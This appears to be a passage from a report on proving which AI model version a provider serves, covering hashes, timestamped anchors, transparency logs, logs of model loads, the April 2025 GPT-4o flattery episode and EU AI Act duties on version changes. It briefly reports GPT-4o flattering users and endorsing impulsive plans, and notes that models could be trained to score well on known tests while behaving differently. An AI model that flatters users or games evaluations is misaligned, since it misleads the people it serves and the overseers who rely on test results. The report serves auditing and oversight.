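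Publication rules could also get in the way. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo would therefore need OpenAI's confirmation to publish a hash that an engineer mentioned in conversation, but not one it computed itself. OpenAI can still request redactions of confidential information, but it would have little reason to remove a single hash, which reveals almost nothing about the weights.

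Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give a complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that report included the models' hashes and OpenAI later released one of the models under a new name, the committee could tell that Transluce had already tested it.

These arrangements are new enough to change. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company hopes to help establish best practices. A rule that every published result must include the hash of the tested model would be among the easiest to adopt.

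### A correct hash on a false document

Two-way binding doesn't guarantee that a model card is accurate. If a model scores 61% on a health test and its developer writes 71% in the card, the signature and both hashes can still be valid.

Adding the evaluator's signature makes it harder to misreport a test score, because an evaluator who measured 61% would have to agree to sign a false number. The developer can also add the hash of the full test transcripts to the statement. It then can't rewrite the transcripts without being detected when someone asks to see them, although it could have fabricated them beforehand.

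Honest mistakes pass the same checks. Abraham and Bucknall mention that xAI used its model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. If xAI had signed a statement for the earlier document, the signature would have remained valid despite the error. A correct hash proves only which model a card describes, even when the card is wrong.

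## Anchors in time and what a changed hash between them shows

The fifth premise is that the developer recorded the hashes when it says it did, and that the record includes every change. An anchor supports this premise better than the developer's own log can. It consists of a time, the hash of the model and the hash of its documentation, and someone outside the developer's control vouches for the time.

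To make an anchor, the developer puts both hashes into a signed statement, such as one in the in-toto format, and hashes the statement. The developer then submits only that last hash to an outside service, which never receives the weights or the documents. The service can be a timestamping authority, a public log or a blockchain, and each requires trusting a different party.

### Timestamping authorities

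A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time, taken from a reliable clock, and a unique serial number, then returns the result as a token. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. Years later, anyone with the developer's statement can hash it, find the same hash in the token and verify the authority's signature, which shows that the statement existed by the time in the token.

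The timestamping authority doesn't put the customer's name in the token, so the token alone doesn't show who made the statement. The developer can solve this by signing the statement first and then timestamping the signature.

Anyone who relies on a token trusts the authority to keep its clock accurate and its private key secret. Someone who stole the key could produce tokens with any date. After a theft, nobody can rely on any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones, unless the authority kept a trustworthy list of all the tokens it issued. Adams and colleagues also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, since a forger would then need both keys.

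Tokens are also less useful for this purpose because they are private. A developer could timestamp ten different model hashes on March 5 and later show only the one that suited it. No one could tell from that token that the other nine existed.

### Public logs

A transparency log is a public list that allows additions but no deletions or edits. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of the programming language Go, which keeps the hashes of all its modules in such a log. If an attacker releases a malicious module, anyone can see its entry.

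The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes two short proofs that let people check the log without downloading all of it. Its example log has seven entries. Below, H(1–2) means the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the log supplies H(3), H(1–2) and H(5–7):

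1. The auditor hashes entry 4 and combines the result with H(3) to get H(3–4).
2. Combining this with H(1–2) gives H(1–4).
3. Combining this with H(5–7) gives the root, which must match the published one.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries. The log now supplies H(3), H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–7). The auditor combines H(1–2) with H(3) to recompute the saved root, then uses all four hashes to recompute the current root. If both match, nobody has altered or removed the first three entries. Even for a log with a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes, which is less than 1 KB.

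The proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two logs and showing one to the auditor and the other to customers, so Laurie and colleagues treat the log as a party that users have to trust. Outside witnesses reduce the need for trust by checking that each new root is consistent with the last and signing it. An operator who wanted to show two versions would then need their help.

Rekor is the log that Sigstore uses for signatures on models and other software. It makes entries public and establishes their order. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the current version no longer returns a signed time with each entry. The signer's software instead gets a token from a separate timestamping authority.

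Because the log is public, outsiders can look for anchors the developer would rather not show them. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a similar search. NVIDIA wants to find any entry under its release-signing identity that doesn't belong to a real release, which would suggest that somebody had misused the identity. In the old version of Rekor, the search ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so it could never catch up. The new version lets software read entries in batches of 256, which makes the search about a hundred times faster. An auditor could use the same method to list every model hash a developer had signed under a given identity.

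Nothing forces a developer to use the log, however. Laurie and colleagues wrote their standard for the certificates that identify websites, and they intend browsers eventually to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, so issuers will have to log every certificate they want people to use. An AI customer's software can't reject an unlogged model this way, because it receives only the answers and can't compute the model's hash.

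### Blockchains

The Bitcoin blockchain is a public list of transactions, grouped into blocks that each contain the hash of the previous one. Adding a block takes an enormous amount of computation. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo that computation for that block and every block after it.

OpenTimestamps, which the programmer Peter Todd created in 2016, uses Bitcoin to date files. A server collects hashes from many users, combines them in a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user gets a proof that links their hash to the transaction. Todd points out that one transaction can cover any number of hashes, so the service can be free. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* adds that users don't have to register.

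A user receives a proof in about a second, but at first it contains only the server's address, according to *OpenTimestamps Viewer*. Until the server publishes its Bitcoin transaction, the user has to trust the server. After that, the proof depends on nobody having rewritten Bitcoin's history. The time in a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a monthly anchor.

OpenTimestamps puts only a combined root in the blockchain, so outsiders can't count how many model hashes a developer has timestamped. A public log entry with a token from a timestamping authority is therefore the better basis for an anchor. An OpenTimestamps proof is still worth adding because it is free and stays valid if someone steals the authority's key.

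### What an anchor leaves open

An anchor proves that both hashes existed by a certain time, but not that the developer ever served the model. A developer could anchor its well-tested March model every month while serving customers a cheaper one, and all the anchors would be valid.

An anchor also doesn't rule out that the developer recorded another hash and kept it secret. To make this harder, the developer can commit in advance to a single series of anchors, using one log and one signing identity, in which each anchor has a number and includes the hash of the previous anchor. Two different anchors with the same number would then be proof of cheating. But somebody has to find the second anchor, which may never happen if the developer made it with a private token.

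Anchoring the documentation also prevents the developer from backdating changes to it. If a customer complains in September that the model gives poor medical advice, the developer can't add a warning to the model card and claim that it was there in March.

### The four-case rule

With two anchors, an auditor can compare the hashes of the model and those of the documentation. There are four possible results:

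| Hash of the model | Hash of the documentation | What it means | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both are as they were at the earlier anchor | Whether something changed and changed back in between |
| Same | Changed | The developer revised the documents but not the model | What the developer added, corrected or removed |
| Changed | Changed | The developer may have documented an update | Whether the new documents describe the new model |
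| Changed | Same | The model files changed and the documents did not | Whether there is an innocent cause; if not, this is an undocumented update |

If the hashes of a model and its documentation have both changed, then both files have changed, but the documentation may still not describe the new model adequately. Both hashes change if a developer retrains its model and only corrects a comma in the model card, just as they would if it repeated every test and published the new scores. In its release notes for November 5, 2024, for example, OpenAI said that it had updated GPT-4o mini and which users would get the new version, but not what was different. Adding a note like this changes the documentation's hash but gives readers little information about the new model.

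If the card includes the model's hash, the auditor can check whether the new card lists the new hash. If the model has changed but the card has not, the card still lists the old hash, which does not match the record of the model in use.

The result also depends on which documents the developer hashes. If an anchor covers only the system card, an update that the developer announced in its release notes will look undocumented. The developer should make a manifest of all the documents about the model and anchor the manifest's hash. If a page of release notes covers many models, the developer should first split it by model, or an entry about one model will change the documentation hash of all the others.

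### Six months of anchors

Suppose a provider makes an anchor on the fifth of each month, beginning with the release of its model in March. The hashes are again invented and shortened:

| Anchor | Model | Documentation | Compared with the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | 7c1e90 | a94f02 | |
| April 5 | 7c1e90 | a94f02 | Nothing changed |
| May 5 | 7c1e90 | 5d70be | Only the documentation changed |
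| June 5 | 7c1e90 | 5d70be | Nothing changed |
| July 5 | e2f846 | 5d70be | Only the model changed |
| August 5 | e2f846 | 5d70be | Nothing changed |
| September 5 | e2f846 | c1938d | Only the documentation changed |

The auditor compares the April and May editions of the card and finds that the provider corrected one score. In July the model has a new hash, but the documentation's hash is unchanged. The provider confirms that it trained the model further and replaced the old version. The September edition of the card is the first to describe the new version.

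The provider therefore changed the model between June 5 and July 5 and documented the change between August 5 and September 5. For at least 31 days and at most 92, the documentation described the old model. The provider can't claim that it revised the card in July, because the August anchor still has the old hash.

An auditor who compared only the March and September anchors would have found two changed hashes and might have concluded that the provider documented its update on time. The anchors in between show that the provider documented it late.

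The firm that makes software for clinics can use the same dates. If the anchors reflect what the provider served, the firm was still using the model from the March card on June 5, and had a different one by July 5. Either version could have produced an answer from the month in between. The firm can narrow this down only by asking the provider for the exact date of the change.

### Innocent causes of a changed hash

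A new model hash doesn't always mean that the provider has changed the model its customers use. There are several other explanations:

- The provider saved the same numbers in different files. A tensor hash will be the same for both sets.
- The provider changed its hashing method, such as the block size or the order of the manifest. The auditor can hash the old files by the new method and compare the result with the new anchor.
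- The provider added a different secret number to the weights before hashing them. If it shows the auditor both numbers, the auditor can recompute both hashes.
- The provider serves a 16-bit and an 8-bit copy of the model, and somebody anchored the wrong one. The other hash should already be in the provider's records. A separate series of anchors for each copy prevents the mistake.
- An employee anchored a test model that never went into service. The servers' records should show that they never loaded it.
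- A disk error altered a few bytes of a file. A comparison with a backup will show how many.

Most of these checks require both the old and new files. If the provider has deleted the old weights, it may be unable to prove its explanation, in which case the auditor should treat the change as undocumented. An outsider without access to the files can only note the changed hash and ask about it.

### Changes between two anchors

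Comparing anchors doesn't reveal a change that the provider reversed before the next anchor. The less time a change lasted, the more likely it is to be missed.

Suppose the anchors are evenly spaced, a time T apart, and a provider serves a different model for a shorter time L. An anchor falls within that period only if the period begins less than L before the anchor. If the change is equally likely to begin at any moment, the probability of catching it is L/T. With weekly anchors, a six-hour change has a 6 in 168 chance of being caught, or about 3.6%. A change that lasts at least T will always include an anchor.

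| Length of the change | Daily anchors | Weekly anchors | Anchors every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 25% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 days | 100% | 43% | 10% |
| 5 days | 100% | 71% | 17% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 23% |

The instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025 were live for 16 hours. If xAI had anchored the hash of the complete system prompt every week, the anchors would have had about a 90% chance of missing them.

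The table doesn't apply to a provider that cheats, because the provider can time its switches to fall between anchors. If the anchors come at noon every Monday, it can switch to a cheaper model at 12:05 and back at 11:55 the following Monday. The cheaper model would answer customers about 99.9% of the time, and every anchor would show the right hash.

Anchoring at random times prevents this. Suppose anchors occur independently at random moments, one a day on average (a Poisson process). If we divide three days into n short intervals, each has a probability of about 3/n of containing an anchor, so the probability that none does is about (1 − 3/n)<sup>n</sup>. As n grows, this approaches e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. The anchors therefore catch a three-day change about 95% of the time. In general, the probability of catching a change of length L is 1 − e<sup>−L/T</sup>, where T is the average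 time between anchors.

Random anchors are slightly worse than regular ones at catching accidental changes. Daily anchors at a fixed time are sure to catch a change that lasts three days, while random ones miss it one time in twenty. The chance of catching a six-hour change is 25% with fixed-time anchors and 22% with random ones. A provider can easily use both, since an anchor costs almost nothing once the software exists.

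If the provider randomises each anchor's time independently, the time of the last anchor doesn't help it predict the next. With one anchor at a random moment each day, the provider would know after that day's anchor that no other was due before midnight, and could switch models until then. With independent times, the provider also gains nothing by spreading out its use of the wrong model, because 72 separate hours are as likely to include an anchor as three days in a row.

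Someone other than the provider must also choose when anchors are made. An auditor could request them without warning, or a program could check a public source of random numbers every minute and request an anchor with a probability of 1 in 1,440. The provider must answer quickly, or it could switch back to the documented model before replying.

All these probabilities assume that the anchor records the model actually running. A provider willing to lie doesn't need to switch back to the March model, because it can answer every request with the hash of the March files. Requesting hashes at random times protects against a provider that switches models to evade checks but reports its hashes correctly. Detecting false reports requires evidence from the servers themselves.

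### A log of every model load

A provider can avoid most of these gaps by recording every change instead of taking samples. Each time a server loads a model, the serving software writes an entry with the time, the server's name, the hash of the model's files, a sequence number and the hash of the previous entry. The pipeline in *SLAI T-Rex*, the report on further training of DeepSeek's models, already writes a similar record whenever it deploys a model.

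The provider anchors the hash of the latest log entry once a week. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the anchored hash covers the whole chain up to that point. If the provider later edits or deletes an entry made before the anchor, the hashes of all later entries change and the chain no longer matches the anchored hash. If the provider switches to another model for six hours, the log will contain two entries, one for loading that model and one for reloading the original. An auditor who reads a complete log will always find the switch, while weekly anchors of the model hash alone would miss it about 96% of the time.

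The provider can still rewrite entries added since the last anchor. With weekly anchors, it has up to seven days to remove an embarrassing entry and rebuild the chain. Hourly anchors reduce this to an hour.

The log's weakness is that it can be incomplete. If somebody starts a server without the logging software, the log has no entry for it and no gap in its entry numbers. The log can also miss changes to a running server, such as a new adapter or system prompt, unless the software records those too.

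If every server writes a log entry every few minutes while it runs, an auditor can check for servers missing from the log by comparing the logged servers' total capacity with the traffic. If the logged servers could have handled only 60% of a day's requests, other machines must have answered the rest. This comparison would expose a large omission, but it would miss a few unlogged servers for a small group of customers because the difference would be within normal variation. Hardware that signs a statement about what it loaded can provide stronger evidence.

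### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to work out what anchors would have shown. The table below assumes that OpenAI restored exactly the weight files it had used before the update.

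| Date | What OpenAI did | Weights in ChatGPT | Release notes for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began to roll out the update | Old and new | Unchanged |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the rollout | New | New entry |
| Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt late at night | New | Unchanged |
| Monday, April 28 | Began to restore the previous version | Old and new | Unchanged |
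| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished restoring it, after about 24 hours | Old | New entry |

Anchors on April 1 and May 1 would not have shown the update, because the weights had the same hash on both days. The new weights were in general use for about three days, so weekly anchors would have had a 43% chance of recording them. Including the rollout and rollback, the new weights were in use for about five days, which raises the chance to 71%.

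While OpenAI was moving users from one version to another, a single model hash would have been wrong for some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by April 29 and paying users got it later that day. An anchor made between those two times would have needed both hashes, and preferably the share of traffic each model received.

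Daily anchors would have caught the update, but the four-case rule would not have classed it as undocumented, because the weights and the release notes both changed on April 25. In the new entry, OpenAI promised better problem-solving and a model that was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It didn't mention that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had contributed to the flattery. OpenAI later admitted that the notes contained too little information.

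An anchor that covered only the weights and the system card might have given a different result. OpenAI describes its safety testing in such cards for big new launches, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. If the card stayed the same, the anchor would have classed the update as undocumented, which would have been a more useful warning for anyone relying on the card's test results.

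The April 27 change to the system prompt fits the rule's definition of an undocumented update better than the new weights do. The release notes have no entry for it, although OpenAI described it in its May 2 account. Anchors of the whole system on Saturday and early Monday would have shown that the prompt's hash had changed while the documentation had not. Two weeks later, OpenAI added an entry when it changed GPT-4o's instructions about generating images, so it can document changes of this kind.

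Before the rollout, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, as it normally does. An anchor of ChatGPT's main model would not have covered that test, but a log of every model load would have. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that the update was at first available only in ChatGPT, so developers who used GPT-4o through the API needed a separate series of anchors.

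A clearer case came six weeks later, on June 6, 2025, when OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, because OpenAI's monitoring had detected more potentially harmful content. OpenAI had deployed this version less than a week earlier to adjust the length of answers, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. An anchor in those few days would have shown that the model had changed but the documentation had not.

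Anchors would have let a researcher who noticed GPT-4o's new tone on April 26 confirm that the weights had changed the day before, without waiting for OpenAI to explain. They would not have shown that the model had started flattering users. OpenAI's own test results had looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured flattery.

### Keeping an anchor valid for ten years

A court or regulator may want to check an anchor ten years after the developer made it. By then the timestamping authority may have closed, and its signature algorithm may no longer be secure.

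The risk to signatures became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

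Outsiders can't tell for certain which records this puts at risk. But the advice is to adopt the new standards, which replace algorithms for signing and exchanging keys, not SHA-256, so the weaknesses are more likely to concern signatures or key exchange than hash functions.

If someone could forge signatures without stealing the keys, the signed parts of an anchor would be vulnerable. The forger could make an authority's token dated March 5, 2026, and could perhaps also forge the developer's signature on the statement and the log's signature on its root. Merkle trees and chains of entries depend only on hashes, so forged signatures wouldn't affect them. An OpenTimestamps proof is similarly protected, since a person who could forge Bitcoin signatures could steal coins but couldn't insert a hash into an old block.

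Adams and colleagues anticipated that signatures would age and recommended timestamping old tokens again. It works like this:

1. In March 2026 an authority signs a token with one of today's algorithms.
2. In early 2027 the developer sends the hash of that token to an authority that uses a post-quantum signature, and receives a second token.
3. In 2036 a court checks the second token. It proves that the first one existed in early 2027. If nobody could forge the old signature at that time, the first token is genuine.

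The developer has to renew the token before forgery becomes possible, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates when they discovered the new weaknesses. A court in 2036 may not know when somebody could first have forged a 2026 signature, so developers should renew their tokens soon. A developer that also made an OpenTimestamps proof in March 2026 has a date that doesn't depend on the old signature.

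If SHA-256 itself weakened, a second timestamp on the old token would not be enough, because someone might be able to produce other weights with the same hash. The developer would still need to have the original weights and documents, so that it could hash them again with a stronger function and timestamp the new hashes together with the old token.

A post-quantum signature may not last ten years either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US post-quantum standards. Experts quoted in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* consider the attack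 far short of breaking either standard.

For records that must last, being able to change algorithms therefore matters more than which one is chosen. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws the same lesson for government systems. A developer can get two tokens with unrelated signature algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both. One could use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that builds signatures entirely from hash functions. This adds little new risk because an anchor already depends on a hash function.

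The developer also has to keep the proofs, because Sigstore periodically starts a new Rekor log, freezes the old one soon afterwards and eventually shuts it down. Sigstore therefore advises users to store the inclusion proof with the signed files. The developer should also store the log's public key and the authority's certificate there, because a court can't check a signature without them.

Finally, somebody has to keep the weights and the documents themselves, because without them a hash from 2026 can't show anyone in 2036 what the model was or what its card reported. Storing 140 GB for ten years costs very little.

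## What the law requires when a version changes

A changed hash shows that a file has changed, but the law determines whether the provider must then update its documentation or repeat its tests. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with separate duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and providers of general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-5.4. The Act doesn't require either group to use hashes.

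### Documentation of high-risk systems

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the contents. Four items concern versions:

- the version of the system and how it relates to previous versions
- the versions of other relevant software, and any requirements for updating them
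- a detailed description of changes that the provider has planned in advance
- a description of relevant changes during the system's life

A provider can meet the first requirement by calling the system version 2.3 and noting that it replaced 2.2. However, two different sets of weights could still have the same version number.

Annex IV also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The signatures show who vouches for the results, but a report doesn't identify which weights were tested unless it includes a hash. A provider could add the root hash of the system manifest to each report with almost no effort.

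Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The article covers only documents, so the provider may delete the model weights that its test reports describe.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, the provider does this check itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

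Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance. Neither would alter the hash of the weights. Under the same recital, a system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment if the provider planned and assessed the changes beforehand, even if its weights have a new hash every day.

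CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, works through the example of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The table adapts several of its cases and adds the last one:

| Change | Hash of the weights | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's maker retrains it on recent applications, as planned in the first assessment | Different | No, if the results stay within the planned limits |
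| The maker replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Different | Depends on the first assessment and the effect on compliance |
| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Same | Unclear |
| The retailer also uses the software to decide promotions | Same | Probably, because the purpose has changed |
| The maker saves the same weights in another file format | Different | No |

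The hash of the weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the law requires a new assessment. A hash of the whole system would change with the lower shortlist score, but not with the new use for promotions, because that use doesn't change any of the system's files.

A provider can reduce the number of later changes that count as substantial by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. It can't list the hashes of versions that don't exist yet, so it has to describe what it may change and within what limits. An auditor can then use the hash record to find each new version and check it against that description.

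A planned change to one system can still cause problems in systems that use its output. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses this estimate to set the alarm thresholds for monitoring the patient afterwards. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system now receives risk scores that differ from those its maker tested it with, so it may perform worse even though its own files and their hashes have not changed.

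### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including test results, and keep it up to date. On request, they must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give some of it to companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

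Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run, even after release, counts as the same model. DeepSeek's preview and official releases of V4-Flash differed only in the later stages of training, so they would probably count as two versions of one model. Legally, one model can therefore have many weight hashes, and the provider's main duty after an update is to revise the existing documentation.

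The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to do this, though providers can comply with the Act in other ways. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's documentation measures are in the *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online.

Measure 1.1 commits signatories to update the documentation when there are "relevant changes", including changes in new versions of the same model, and to keep the earlier editions. The chapter doesn't define "relevant". Signatories must keep old editions until ten years after the model goes on the market. Read literally, this period doesn't restart with each update, so a provider that revised its documentation nine years after the model went on the market would have to keep the replaced edition for only one more year.

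Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the quality and integrity of the documentation and protect it from "unintended alterations". Hashing each edition does this well. But the measure doesn't cover deliberate changes. A provider could rewrite an old edition and replace the hash in its own records without detection, unless it had recorded the original hash with an outside party.

### The "model authenticity" item

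Signatories can record the required information in the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. Under "model authenticity", the provider must supply evidence of where the model came from and that it is genuine, but only "where available". The suggested evidence is a secure hash "if binaries are distributed", that is, if customers receive the model's files, or "the URL endpoint in the case of a service".

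An endpoint is the web address to which customers send their requests. It doesn't identify a version, because a provider can change the model behind it without changing the address. Many providers also serve several models at one address and use the model name in each request to choose between them. That name may be an alias, as deepseek-chat was. If the AI Office had asked for proof of authenticity in March and again in September, it could have received the same correct address both times for two different models.

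The form's distinction has a reason, since users of a hosted service have no files to hash. But a regulator could still use a hosted model's hash. If the hash changed between two requests, the regulator could ask for the documentation of the change. A provider that reported a false hash would risk a fine for giving the authorities incorrect information.

The form also has boxes that show who should receive each item. Only the AI Office and national authorities receive the evidence of authenticity, and only if the AI Office asks for it. Companies that build on the model receive the names of the versions the documentation covers. The firm that makes software for clinics would therefore learn the name gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 but not the hash of that version's weights.

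The firm could still ask the provider for a hash. Under Measure 1.2, signatories give such companies further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. A provider might reply that a hash doesn't help anyone understand a model. A contract would be more reliable. If the firm's software counts as high-risk, Article 25 will require a written agreement with the model's provider about the information and technical access the firm needs. The firm could ask for a clause requiring the provider to supply a signed hash with each new version.

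### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24, postponed most of the high-risk rules, but the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

| Duty | Who it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation up to date (Article 53) | General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 |
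| The same | General-purpose models released earlier | August 2, 2027 |
| Keep documentation up to date and store it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18) | High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| The same | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the deadline for older general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43 of the Act, but in practice the article has nothing to apply to until December 2027, when the rules that classify a system as high-risk start.

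According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The article mentions no requests about version records, but the Commission could use the same power to ask for them.

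Technical standards could eventually require hashes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gives some providers a reason to prove that their systems have not changed. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A company that sells recruitment software in November 2027 could anchor the hash of the complete system and use it years later to show that it was still selling the same system. If the hash had changed, the company would have to explain why the change to the system was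 not significant.

The AI Office gained new powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep data and documents needed for supervision. It could perhaps use such an order to make a company keep the weights of a replaced version, which the ordinary documentation rules don't require.

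### Which changes should count

Terms such as "relevant changes" and "substantial modification" leave providers a lot of room for interpretation. The Commission's guidelines include a numerical test for one situation, when a company modifies somebody else's general-purpose model. As a rough guide, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the limit would be 10<sup>25</sup>.

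The advantage of this test is that a company can measure its own computation and knows before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, and the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler required no training.

Abraham and Bucknall similarly criticize the threshold for mainly concerning further training and missing many changes to the rest of the system. They describe it as a test under Article 25, but that article concerns high-risk systems, while the threshold concerns who becomes responsible for a general-purpose model. It was not meant to decide when a provider must report its own updates.

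CERRE recommends judging changes by their effects. It proposes that the AI Office publish criteria, such as whether a change adds functions that create new risks or significantly affects accuracy or bias. The Office would also publish lists of changes that do and don't count. CERRE notes that EU guidance on medical devices already includes examples and a flowchart for software changes. This approach would cover changes to prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to weights.

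This approach makes outcomes less predictable. The CERRE paper accepts that providers would still have to judge individual cases, and a provider has an interest in classifying its own update as minor. The paper also warns that too broad a definition could lead companies to stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although the paper gives its author's personal views. The warning is still reasonable, since a provider that has to repeat an assessment for every security fix may delay the fix.

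Judging each update separately can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose ten updates each lower the accuracy of recruitment software for older applicants by half a percentage point. None looks substantial, but together they lower accuracy by five points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of the cumulative effect, though it notes the extra burden. Such a check needs a fixed starting point. If the provider has kept the weights it originally assessed and recorded their hash, an auditor can test the current version against them.

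It is also unresolved how the law applies when a company tries a new version on a small share of users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. CERRE points out that the law could treat such a trial as research, which is largely exempt, or as deployment of a modified system.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do | What a hash can show |
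|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability or refuses far fewer requests in a fixed safety test | Repeat the full evaluation | Only that the files changed |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation | Only that the files changed |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier or the routing | Log a disclosure within a fixed time | The change itself, if the manifest covers that component |

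The advantage is that small changes require less work. For example, a provider that adds a sentence to its system prompt would have to record the change but would not have to repeat every test, unless the sentence changed the model's behaviour enough to set off another trigger.

The capability and drift triggers depend on the choice of tests and thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that someone must decide which behaviours matter. Providers could also train their models to score consistently on known tests while their behaviour changed in ways the tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. The tests could also miss the problem, as OpenAI's release tests did with GPT-4o's flattery. A drift trigger with a wide range of prompts would have had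 a better chance of catching it.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because the rules would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes quietly, but reply that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because many providers' terms of service restrict such tests. Their proposal works less well for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can modify a copy and the original developer may never know.

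The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because it doesn't depend on a threshold. However, Abraham and Bucknall's list of components leaves out the weights. A provider could replace the weights without having to report it, as long as the tests for the other two triggers showed no large difference. Adding the weights to the list would solve this, because every change to their tensor hash would then require at least a short log entry.

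### California and other laws

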